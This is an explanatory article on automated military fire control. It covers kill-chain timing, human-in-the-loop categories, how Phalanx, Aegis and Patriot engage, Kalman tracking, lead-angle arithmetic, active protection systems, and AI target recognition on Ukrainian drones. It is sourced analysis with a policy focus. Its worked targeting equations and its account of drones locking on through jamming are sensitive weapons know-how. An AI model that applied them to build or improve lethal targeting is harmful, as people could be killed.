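# Drone swarms and automated fire control: how machines carry out military decisions at high speed

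## The steps from detection to firing and how long each takes

Fire control means the sensors, computing and mechanisms that work out where and when a weapon must fire to hit. Automated fire control uses sensors and computers to track a target, aim a weapon at it and, in some systems, fire without waiting for a person. Warships have carried guns that do all of this automatically against incoming missiles since about 1980. Drone swarms, which are newer, are groups of drones that adjust their actions to one another by exchanging or observing information, without a pilot for each.

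Armed forces describe an attack as a kill chain, a sequence of steps: find the target, identify it, track it, decide whether to attack, fire, and assess the result. An engagement is one use of a weapon against a target, from choosing the target to the result. Some steps take thousandths of a second and others hours, so a statement about how fast a weapon "decides" means little unless it specifies the step.

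### One ship, one missile

An anti-ship missile might fly 5 m above the waves towards a warship whose radar antenna is 20 m above the water.

The radar pulse travels at the speed of light, so it reaches a missile 28 km away and returns in about a fifth of a millisecond. The delay comes from the antenna, which rotates on many ships. The SMART-S Mk2, a Dutch naval search radar, makes 13.5 turns a minute in surveillance mode and 27 in defence mode, so its beam crosses the same piece of sea every 4.4 or 2.2 seconds. Because waves, birds and interference also produce echoes, the computer needs several echoes along a plausible path before it opens a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position and velocity. If three echoes are enough, confirming the track takes two turns of the antenna, or between four and nine seconds. After that, a radar that steers its beam electronically can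 update the track many times a second.

In the identification step, software can match a single camera image to a known type of aircraft or missile within tens of milliseconds. Working out where the object is heading, and whether a particular ship is its target, requires watching it move for several seconds. During attacks on shipping by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, the crew of the destroyer USS Carney had seconds to detect a missile, judge whether it was inbound and choose a response, according to Task & Purpose.

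Next, someone has to decide whether to engage and with which weapon. US destroyer crews often have only seconds to do this in the combat information center, the room from which they fight the ship, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*. In the television broadcast behind that article, transcribed as Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Commander Justin Smith, captain of the USS Mason, said that he could see an anti-ship ballistic missile one to two minutes out, which gave him 9 to 15 seconds to decide what to do. He therefore had between a thirteenth and a quarter of the warning time to decide. The rest presumably goes on building the track beforehand and on the defending missile's flight afterwards. A ballistic missile arrives from high up at around 3,000 miles an hour (1.3 km/s), so its geometry differs from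 that of the low flyer in the example. Smith's figures are recollections from an interview, and nobody has published timings to compare them with, but his superior, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, gave the same range.

Once the order to fire is given, fire control again works in milliseconds. The computer predicts where the missile will be when the shot arrives and corrects the aim with every new measurement. An ordinary video camera takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, and in that time a missile at 300 m/s moves 10 m, more than its own length. No gunner could make such corrections by hand. The next section explains how automatic ship guns and vehicle protection systems make them. Assessment, the last step, takes seconds. The crew or the computer watches whether the track ends, continues or breaks into pieces.

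This sequence leaves out the slowest step, which is judging whether an attack would be lawful and wise. That depends on what the object is, who is near it, what harm the shot might do and what the other side is likely to do next. People need at least minutes to answer such questions, and staffs may take days. A captain with 15 seconds can only apply decisions made beforehand. Sometimes he has a little more time because the enemy sends a drone to find the target before launching a missile. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the carrier group in the Red Sea, said in the Rev transcript that his ships would detect a Houthi reconnaissance drone and then, five or ten minutes later, a missile launch.

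### Who decides, and the words for it

Three phrases describe a person's role in the decision to fire. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system engages and no person can intervene in time. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article on the war in Ukraine, defines the phrases in nearly the same way, except that "out of the loop" means the system is designed to work without anyone authorising or supervising it. The difference matters for very short engagements, because a vehicle's crew may supervise an automatic defence all day and be able to switch it off at any time, but still have no chance of stopping any single shot.

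The US military classifies weapons differently, by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be one particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. The system may find, track and prioritize candidates, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator chooses which targets or groups to attack. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system falls between the two because it selects targets itself but lets operators halt an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

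These definitions don't mention artificial intelligence, so an old weapon with a few fixed rules can be autonomous, while a new drone full of image-recognition software can be semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the Israeli Harpy, which has homed in on enemy radar emissions since the early 1990s, arguably meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. The article also roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones.

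The match is loose. A homing missile of the "fire and forget" kind counts as semi-autonomous if its users take care that only the intended target lies in front of its seeker when the seeker switches on. A person is in the loop at launch, and for the rest of the flight nobody may be able to call the missile back. The category can also depend on orders instead of hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the person in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because its users choose to let it act alone. That seems right, and it has an awkward consequence: an outsider who inspects the machine cannot tell from the machine which category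 it is in. (In 2026 the White House ordered a review of the directive, so the American wording may change.)

Separate software works in headquarters, much earlier than the weapons described so far. It sifts images and intercepted messages and proposes targets to staff. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these decision-support systems from AI in weapons. It divides the weapons into those that use AI for the last stretch to the target, those that act alone throughout an engagement, and swarms. The paper makes these distinctions because a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another.

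Fire control starts from a target and solves a problem of motion, and its answer proves right or wrong within seconds. Target-proposing software, used at headquarters, starts from a mass of data and produces a list of possible targets hours before anyone fires. A fire control failure makes the shot miss or hit something close by, while a failure in the target-proposing software may send a perfectly aimed weapon into the wrong building. A person has time, at least in principle, to check the proposed targets before the weapon is fired.

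### A time budget

How much time a ship has depends first on how far its radar can reach. Radar waves travel nearly straight and the Earth curves away beneath them, so a low-flying missile stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. The rule of thumb in *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a US Navy handbook page, comes to this in metric units:

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the distance in kilometres at which the radar can first detect the object, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the object in metres. The constant allows for the slight downward bending of radar waves in the atmosphere, which engineers represent by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. For an antenna at 20 m and a missile at 5 m, the square roots are 4.47 and 2.24, and d is about 28 km. A subsonic missile at 300 m/s covers that distance in 92 seconds, and a supersonic one at 900 m/s covers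 it in 31 seconds.

The distance to the horizon depends on the square roots of the heights, so a taller mast adds little warning time. Doubling the antenna's height to 40 m moves the horizon out by less than 8 km, which adds about 25 seconds against the slower missile. The 92 seconds are also an upper limit, because echoes from the waves can hide a low missile for a while after it crosses the horizon.

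The table compares these two cases with a small drone and a rocket-propelled grenade. The last column subtracts 15 seconds, the longer of the two decision times the American officers gave.

| Threat | Distance when first detected | Speed | Time to impact | Left after a 15-second decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile, flying low | 28 km | 300 m/s | 92 s | 77 s |
| Supersonic missile, flying low | 28 km | 900 m/s | 31 s | 16 s |
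| Small drone | 1 km | 40 m/s | 25 s | 10 s |
| Rocket grenade fired at a vehicle | 100 m | 250 m/s | 0.4 s | none |

The time left must also cover the other steps. As a rough calculation, suppose that confirming the track takes 9 seconds, identification 5 and the decision 15. After those 29 seconds, the subsonic missile is still 19 km away. A defending missile that averages 900 m/s meets it about 16 seconds later, some 14 km from the ship, which leaves time to look and fire again if it misses. The same 29 seconds leave less than two before the supersonic missile hits. A faster crew that confirms the track in 4 seconds and decides in 9 could fire with about 12 seconds left and meet the missile 5 to 6 km out, but if that shot missed, a second decision at human pace would come too late. The identification time and the interceptor's speed are round assumptions, and other values would shift the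 results by some seconds. A person could still approve the first shot against a supersonic missile if all goes well, and automation would still mostly add the chance of a second.

The ship's last layer of defence has less time. During the Red Sea campaign, a US destroyer used its close-in gun, a rapid-firing cannon with its own radar, to stop a cruise missile about a mile away. If the missile flew at 300 m/s, it was a little over five seconds from the ship. A person could have pressed a button in that time but could hardly have considered whether to fire.

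A system that protects a vehicle against the grenade has to fire automatically to be of any use, because a crew member doesn't have time even to press a button. Someone who expected an attack at that very moment and had no choice to make would still need about a quarter of a second to react. That would leave 0.15 seconds for the defence to aim, fire and reach the grenade.

### Speed, numbers and lost links

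Only a few engagements are too fast for a person to take part: defending against the grenade, the last seconds before a missile hits, and perhaps the second shot at a supersonic missile. A single drone flying at 40 m/s leaves 25 seconds, which is enough time for a person to act and more than a destroyer captain had against a ballistic missile. Militaries still automate their defence against drones, usually because many drones can attack at once.

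According to Task & Purpose, the Houthis fired twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours. Spread evenly, they would arrive 43 minutes apart, and a crew could handle them one by one. If fourteen subsonic missiles had come over the horizon together, the same crew would have had 92 seconds for all of them, or about six and a half seconds each, which is less than the shortest decision time in the officers' accounts. This would be a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defence can engage in the time available. The U.S. Department of Defense exempts some supervised defensive systems from its special senior review if they respond to "time-critical or saturation attacks" and engage equipment, not people.

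Ukraine's Octopus, a drone that hunts other drones, is automated to handle large numbers of targets. Its makers designed it to intercept under preset rules, without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring individual approval in a mass attack could lead to more civilian and military deaths than it prevents. The arithmetic above makes this plausible, though the article gives no casualty figures to support it. The argument applies to defence against machines in the air, not to attacks on people on the ground, where a wrong identification does far more harm than wasting an interceptor.

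The number of targets can overwhelm the people checking them even when no weapon is in the air. Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, day and night. Staff still validate the targets. Several analysts can share the work, and each decision may allow hours, but there may still be more targets than they can examine carefully.

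The third reason for automating is that the radio link can break. Most small attack drones depend on a pilot who watches their video and steers by radio, and jamming or a hill can cut that connection. The drone may still have minutes of flight left, enough time for a person to decide, but the person cannot reach it. Terminal guidance, the steering of a drone or missile in the last part of its flight, partly solves this problem. Once an operator had selected a target, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a drone that circles and then dives on its target, could keep pursuing it after the data link failed. In June 2025 Ukrainian operators attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones that could also correct their course without a signal. According to Just Security, people still made the final selection of targets.

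Letting a drone look for a new target after it loses its link is a much larger step, because the machine then selects the target. There is less evidence that this has happened in combat than the frequent mention of it suggests. Ukrainian intelligence reported that the V2U, a Russian drone deployed in 2025, can find, select and attack targets without an operator. But Ukraine is Russia's opponent in the war, and the report describes a capability rather than an attack. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer, STM, disputes.

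The three reasons call for different remedies. A sensor that detects the drone at 3 km instead of 1 km triples the time for a decision but does not help with a jammed link. More operators help with large numbers of drones but not with the grenade. A radio that resists jamming would restore the pilot's control over a single drone, but he still could not control a swarm of a hundred.

When a manufacturer or ministry says a weapon executes a decision in milliseconds, that figure usually covers only the last part of a longer process. On a ship, for example, people first decide that any object approaching above a certain speed and from a certain direction counts as hostile, and someone switches the system to automatic. The computer then checks whether an object meets those conditions and fires if it does. In older systems, people wrote the conditions as explicit rules. When a trained image-recognition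 model does the checking, people still define the target beforehand, by choosing the category and the training examples. This definition is less exact, because nobody can list in advance everything the model will accept.

Such choices can come within hours of an attack. Vice Admiral Cooper told a conference that the crew of the destroyer USS Stockdale, which the Houthis later attacked, exchanged data with a naval headquarters ashore and adjusted the radar and their tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before the ship came into danger (Defense One, 2025). People had time to think during those hours that they would not have during the engagement itself.

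A decision made in advance can also go out of date within minutes. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones can recognise a tank in a fraction of a second, but the commander approved an attack on one formation, and American policy leaves unclear whether that approval still covers searching the area for single tanks that may not have belonged to it.

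## How automatic air-defence weapons aim and fire

Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun, carries out the whole sequence from detection to assessment in a single machine. Its history began in October 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made missiles. Navies had prepared to shoot down piloted aircraft, and their ships had no good defence against such small, low-flying missiles. The US Navy tried a prototype at sea in 1973 and installed the first production guns on the carrier USS Coral Sea in 1980. Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, two radars and a computer on one mount, and needs little from the ship besides electricity, cooling water and a compass heading.

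### The firing loop

NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes the engagement step by step. The search radar turns 90 times a minute, so it scans each direction every two-thirds of a second. When it detects an incoming missile, at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km), the computer starts tracking it. The computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could still manoeuvre to hit the ship given its heading and speed, and whether its speed is between a minimum and maximum that the operator can adjust. It ignores any object that fails any of these tests and ranks the rest by urgency. It can process up to six threats at a time.

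None of the tests identifies the object. Phalanx can't read the transponder signals by which friendly aircraft identify themselves, so a friendly jet flying towards the ship at a suitable speed would pass all of them. Goalkeeper, a Dutch close-in gun of the same age, can read those signals. Crews of larger air-defence systems also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft, and the computer uses these to mark zones where it is safe to fire, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

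The table follows one subsonic missile through the loop. The times assume that it flies at 300 m/s.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Radar echoes from all directions | A track for each moving object | 62 s |
| Threat test | Tracks, the ship's own motion, speed limits | A ranked list of threats | 62 to 31 s |
| Tracking | Echoes from a narrow beam on the top threat | A precise, constantly updated position and velocity | from 31 s |
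| Prediction | The precise track, the speed of the shells | The direction in which to point the gun | from 31 s |
| Firing | The aim, and permission from the operator or the mode | Up to 75 shells a second | 12 or 6 s |
| Correction | Radar positions of the shells and the missile | A small shift of the aim | until the kill |
| Kill test | Changes in the missile's track | Cease fire, or switch to the next threat | |

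The two firing times come from conflicting descriptions of the gun. According to NavWeaps, the gun opens fire when the missile is about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) away, while other sources put the distance at about 1 nautical mile (1.9 km). The shorter distance fits the gun's range better. With a muzzle velocity of 1,113 m/s, a shell fired at the longer distance would meet the missile 2.9 km from the ship, about twice the gun's maximum effective range of 1,490 m, while one fired at the shorter distance would meet it at about 1,460 m.

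While the gun fires, the tracking radar follows both the missile and the stream of outgoing shells. The computer compares the two and moves the gun until the stream meets the target, much as a person aims a garden hose by watching the water. The first shells take 1.3 seconds to reach the missile, and in that time the gun fires almost a hundred more. Corrections take effect sooner as the missile comes closer, because a shell fired when the missile is 700 m away reaches it in only half a second. According to NavWeaps, the third shell is usually on target. If so, this accuracy comes from the initial aim rather than from corrections, because the first shell has flown only 30 m when the third leaves the barrel.

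The shells contain no explosive. They either set off the missile's warhead or damage its body so badly that the rush of air tears it apart. The computer counts the missile as destroyed when it vanishes from the radar, or when its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for 21 seconds of firing at the highest rate.

### Estimating the track

Every radar measurement is slightly wrong, so the computer refines its track of the target by repeatedly predicting the next position, measuring it, and correcting the prediction by part of the difference. The standard textbook version of this method is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

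Suppose that the latest estimate puts a missile 9,000 m away, approaching at 300 m/s. A tenth of a second later it should be at 8,970 m, but the radar measures 8,980 m. The true distance probably lies somewhere between the two, and the filter calculates it as follows:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The weight K is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are:

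K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement, where variance is the square of the typical error. If the prediction is typically off by 5 m and the radar by 10 m, K is 25 / (25 + 100), or 0.2. The new estimate is then 8,972 m, and its typical error falls from 5 m to about 4.5 m. The filter adjusts the velocity in a similar way. If the radar repeatedly measures the missile as farther away than predicted, the missile must be slower than estimated.

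Giving new radar measurements a large weight makes the estimate follow a turning missile quickly, but it passes radar errors on to the gun, which makes it jitter. With a small weight, the aim is steady but falls behind when the missile turns. The Kalman filter recalculates the weight at every step, partly from an assumption about how sharply the target can turn. If the designers underestimate this, the estimate lags behind a turning missile even though the filter's calculated error stays small.

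### Aiming ahead of the target

The gun has to point to where the missile will be. The computer looks for the time t at which the distance a shell has travelled equals the distance to the target's predicted position:

s t = |p + v t|

Here s is the shell's average speed, p is the target's present position relative to the gun, v is the target's velocity, and the vertical bars stand for the length of the resulting line.

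Take a target 1,500 m away that flies at 300 m/s at right angles to the gunner's line of sight, and shells that average 1,000 m/s. The present distance, the target's path and the shell's path form a right-angled triangle, so

(1,000 t)² = 1,500² + (300 t)²

and t is 1.57 seconds. In that time the target moves 472 m, and the gun must point 17.5 degrees ahead of it.

Real shells slow down in the air, so their average speed depends on the distance they travel, which isn't known until the problem is solved. Fire-control computers can deal with this by guessing the flight time and then improving the guess. The first guess is the 1.5 seconds a shell would take to reach the target's present position. In that time the target moves 450 m, which puts it 1,566 m from the gun, so the next guess is 1.566 seconds. Repeating the calculation gives 1.572 seconds, and after that the answer hardly changes.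 A computer can repeat the calculation many times between two shots.

If the same target flew straight at the gun, the gun would need no sideways lead and its shells would meet the target after 1.15 seconds. A missile heading for another ship crosses the gun's line of sight, so a close-in gun is much better at protecting its own ship than a neighbouring ship.

The calculation assumes that the target keeps flying straight. If the target starts a turn at five times the acceleration of gravity, about 50 m/s², just as the gun fires, it ends up ½ × 50 × t² metres from the predicted point after t seconds. That is 6 m after half a second, 25 m after one second, 62 m after 1.57 seconds and 225 m after three. An anti-ship missile is well under a metre thick, so even the smallest of these errors is a miss. Doubling the flight time quadruples the error from a turn. The error from a wrong velocity estimate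 grows only in proportion to flight time, so an estimate that is off by 5 m/s puts the aim off by 5 m after one second and 15 m after three.

Adjusting the aim based on where earlier shells went can't remove the error caused by a turn, because the adjustment reflects what the missile did while those shells were in the air. Close-in guns therefore fire many rounds when the missile is close. Farther out, ships use guided missiles, which can change course in flight. An attacking missile that weaves must eventually settle on a course for the ship, so aiming is easiest in the last second or two, when there is little time left to fire.

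### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic

In manual mode, the Phalanx computer does everything up to the shot and recommends firing, and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the same computer fires the gun, and the operator can only stop it. Phalanx can also be on standby and not ready to fire, as it was on the frigate USS Stark when two Iraqi missiles struck the ship in 1987.

Once a crew has activated the Goalkeeper naval gun, it finds a target, destroys it and moves on to the next automatically, while a person watches. Published sources usually give 5.5 seconds as the time it takes to detect and destroy a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. It opens fire when the missile is 1,500 m away and finishes at 300 m, so it fires for less than two seconds. SIPRI assumes that close-in weapons normally run automatically under supervision, because they are the last line of defence,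 but it found too little public information to compare different navies' rules.

Governments don't always describe these modes clearly. In 2014 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that a person authorises every weapon release in British operations, including those of Phalanx. This is literally true in manual mode, but in automatic mode it can only mean that someone authorised the firing beforehand by switching the mode on. Bode and Watts quote the statement in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, and point out that the difference between approving a shot and having a few seconds to veto it can disappear when the system works at machine speed.

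Aegis, the combat system of US destroyers, links a long-range radar with the ship's missiles and guns. NAVSEA, the navy's engineering command, explains that operators select the weapon while the computer calculates the timing and point of interception. Crews can also write rules, known as doctrine statements, that trigger automatic actions against objects meeting specific conditions. This lets them automate the response to one kind of threat and still approve responses to others by hand. According to the research institute SIPRI, fully automatic mode is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

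A crew may change modes during a fight. Whitely, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, imagines an attack on ships equipped with SSDS, another American ship-defence system. Before the attack, the officers enter their self-defence rules. When the approaching aircraft turn hostile, the system alerts the officers, who evaluate the targets, engage them in semi-automatic mode, and switch to full automatic only for the last kills.

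Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, also has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Its radar detects and classifies an object, and the crew in the control station adds information from other sources and applies the rules of engagement. A battalion headquarters coordinates several such stations, and an air force authority above it grants permission to engage. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. In both modes, the crew can abort the missile in flight.

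Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls in *Patriot Wars* learning from one of the contractor's engineers that the company had adapted Patriot's rules for automatic engagement from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space, in a war where a mistaken shot would hardly matter. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where ambiguous tracks are much more likely.

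When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired crude ballistic missiles called Scuds, because such engagements are too fast and complex for a person to approve each step. According to Hawley, the war left the army with more confidence in the mode than was justified, years before Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. He also objects that the mode is nearly all or nothing, since operators have few chances to influence an engagement once it has started. Aegis crews have more choice because they have separate rules for separate threats.

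### When no one can approve the shot

An active protection system defends an armoured vehicle against rockets and missiles. Sensors on the vehicle detect the projectile, a computer evaluates its speed and path as Phalanx does, and a launcher fires a small charge or a blast of pellets at it. In the earlier example, a rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 m away arrived in 0.4 seconds. SIPRI counted 17 models in 2017, the oldest dating from 1978 and seven of them in use. All 17 were designed to complete the engagement without human approval.

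Reaction time is the main measure of quality. A report to the US Congress that SIPRI cites estimates that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 m away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, the system could stop one launched from within 10 m. These distances presumably also allow for detecting the launch and getting the countermeasure to the missile, since a missile at 300 m/s covers only 90 m in 300 milliseconds.

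Israel's Trophy is the best-known example. Its crew can't judge single shots, so they decide whether to drive into a place with the system on, where foot soldiers or civilians may be close to the vehicle. Published descriptions suggest that Trophy on an unmanned vehicle shuts down if the link to the remote operator fails, so at least some designers treated the ability to switch it off as essential.

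Israel used the Trophy active protection system on its Merkava tanks in the 2014 Gaza war and reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006. The comparison is weak because the opponents and terrain were different, but the drop in losses is consistent with the system's purpose. Reports from 2014 mention no civilian casualties from Trophy. American engineers pioneered the technology, but the US military had not formally fielded an active protection system by 2017, partly because it worried about harm to bystanders.

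### The record in combat

Phalanx rarely fires in combat, because longer-range weapons normally stop the attacker first. The last-moment shot mentioned earlier was an exception. On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile that the Houthis had launched towards the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the US command for the Middle East, didn't name the weapon in its announcement, but a senior defence official then confirmed that the ship had used Phalanx and that the missile had come within a nautical mile (Military Times, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, 2024). Houthi cruise missiles are thought to fly at about 1,100 km/h (Tollast, *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, 2024), which left five or six seconds before impact.

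Until then, destroyers had intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to the CNN report quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. A missile takes more than 40 seconds to fly that far, which leaves enough time for the human decisions that naval officers said take 9 to 15 seconds. *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024) reports that US destroyers had fought more than 40 engagements off Yemen between October 2023 and 1 February 2024, and this was the first in which Phalanx shot down a Houthi weapon. Three weeks earlier, the British destroyer HMS Diamond had shot down seven drones in a day, using its guns as well as missiles.

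The Gravely's success shows that the gun can stop a subsonic missile in combat, but one engagement isn't enough to estimate how often it would. The official declined to explain why the ship's longer-range weapons hadn't stopped the missile earlier. The navy also hasn't said whether the gun was in automatic mode, so it's unclear how much the automation contributed.

Tests give better results than combat, but the conditions are easier because the people running a test know that an attack is coming and have the gun switched on. In the 1970s the navy fired several kinds of missile at a retired destroyer carrying a prototype Phalanx, and the gun shot down all of them.

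The army's land version, which protects bases against rockets and mortar shells, has fired more often. It reached Iraq in 2005, and a spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, later said that it had defeated 105 attacks. That figure suggests frequent use, but it doesn't give a success rate without the number of attacks that got through. The army also gave the weapon shells that destroy themselves in the air, because rounds that miss could otherwise fall on people instead of into the water, as they do at sea.

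### Is automatic defence a precedent?

States accepted these weapons with little dispute. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire automatically, under human supervision, when an attack leaves people too little time to respond. SIPRI's count of 89 countries is higher because it includes automatic air-defence systems in which an operator may have to approve the launch. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns on autonomous weapons, acknowledges that Phalanx and Goalkeeper raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer systems do.

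People draw opposite conclusions from this history. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot as evidence that autonomous functions are decades old, and calls for certifying new weapons before the military buys them. In Army AL&T's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military robotics, described others who reason that the armed forces have used full automation before, so there is no need to worry about it now.

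He answered that nobody has used Aegis the way an attacking robot would be used. That would mean setting the ship to its most automatic mode, pointing it at enemy territory and having the whole crew get off. On a real ship, people watch the system and can take back control at once if something goes wrong.

The crew's presence is only one of the conditions that made automatic defence acceptable. In 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, judged that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence seemed to remain under meaningful human control. Its reasons were that they work in relatively controlled surroundings, shoot at munitions instead of people, and let a person override them.

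The small defended area also makes recognition easier. An object coming straight at a warship at 300 m/s can be identified by its movement, because hardly anything civilian behaves that way. The movement of a truck on a road 20 km away doesn't show whether it is military, so a drone that hunts military trucks has to tell them from other trucks by their appearance, over ground that changes as it flies. There are people inside the target and perhaps beside it, and nobody is close enough to notice if the drone is wrong. Urgency is also a weaker excuse for an attacker, who can often wait for a better look, though this may mean losing the target. A crew that waits when a missile is approaching may die.

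Missile defence on ships therefore supports a narrow precedent for letting a machine fire without approval at an incoming munition when people have no time to act. It gives little support to a weapon that searches for targets. The strongest case for extending the precedent would be an interceptor drone such as Ukraine's Octopus, although falling wreckage can still hit someone.

Bode and Watts doubt that even air defence sets a good example. They argue that decades of practice have accustomed armed forces to operators having little real influence on a particular shot, and that states never debated in public whether this was acceptable. They examine five failures in detail, all involving aircraft with people on board. Their evidence is strong against using automatic modes where airliners and friendly jets fly, but less relevant to a close-in gun that fires at a missile over open sea.

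Robotic sentry guns guard a fixed area and can have a crew nearby, like a ship's gun, but they target people. SIPRI found three models, from South Korea and Israel. They recognise a person mainly by heat and movement and can't tell a soldier from a civilian. Phalanx can now also be used against targets with people aboard. The version introduced in 1999 has an additional optical sensor for use against small boats, helicopters and drones, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). The operator can identify a slow boat from the picture before firing, which is hardly possible with a missile six seconds away.

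## How AI recognises and follows targets

Machine learning lets a weapon with an ordinary camera recognise a truck by its appearance, whereas Phalanx recognises a missile by its movement. Engineers collect thousands of images in which people have marked the trucks, and a program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's output agrees with the marks. Varenikova (2026), in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, reports that SkyFall, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, trained its AI on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions of Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities.

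### Boxes, scores and tracks

For each camera frame, the network returns a list of boxes, each with a label, such as "truck" or "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps a truck at 0.91 and drops a possible tank at 0.40. A threshold of 0.3 would keep the tank too, but the system would also misidentify more haystacks and wrecks as targets. The best threshold depends on whether a missed target or a false alarm would do more harm. False alarms are more dangerous on a busy road, where they may kill civilians, than over an empty field, where they waste an interceptor.

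The network treats each frame separately, so a second program, the tracker, has to link the boxes. It predicts where each box should appear in the next frame, much as the Kalman filter predicts a missile's position, and looks for a new box that overlaps the prediction. A common measure of overlap is

overlap = area that both boxes share / area that the two boxes cover together

Suppose the predicted box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the new box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right. They share 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the overlap is 0.6, and the tracker would normally treat them as the same object. When the truck disappears behind a tree, the tracker keeps predicting its position for a while and then stops. When two similar trucks pass each other, the tracker can switch to the wrong one.

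A drone can also follow an object without recognising it. The operator marks a patch of the image, and the software stores the patch and keeps finding it again, even if the object moves. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, described such target locks as a main aim of both Russian and Ukrainian developers. *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025) describes a test in which a pilot chasing a car with an unarmed drone turned the drone round, and his cursor passed over the van he was sitting in. He could have locked the drone on to the van, because the software doesn't identify what the patch contains.

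Distance limits recognition more than it limits this kind of following. At a distance of 1 km, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a strip about 1,150 m across. At that distance, a five-metre van spans 8 pixels and a person less than one. At 300 m, the van spans 28 pixels and the person about 3. A zoom lens enlarges both but shows less of the surroundings. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, the usual range for recognising targets from drones grew from 300 m to about 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions.

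### Why the computer is on the weapon

A larger computer on the ground could run a better network, but the drone would have to send it video and wait for an answer. Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using video from the drone. CSIS's interviewees put the delay on that video link at two to three seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 m.

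The link between pilot and drone often breaks altogether. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 m. A drone flying at 20 m/s takes 10 to 15 seconds to cross that zone, which is when the pilot most needs to steer. A drone with its own computer can lock on to the target from outside the zone and fly through without a signal.

A drone's onboard computer has to be cheap because it usually explodes with the drone, so Ukrainian companies train small neural networks on small collections of images and retrain them often. The TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100 and holds a camera and a small circuit board. One algorithm on the board tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. According to Axe (2026) in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are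 Everywhere*, such guidance came into large-scale use in 2025 on short-range quadcopters and in 2026 on winged drones that reach supply roads up to about 240 km behind the front.

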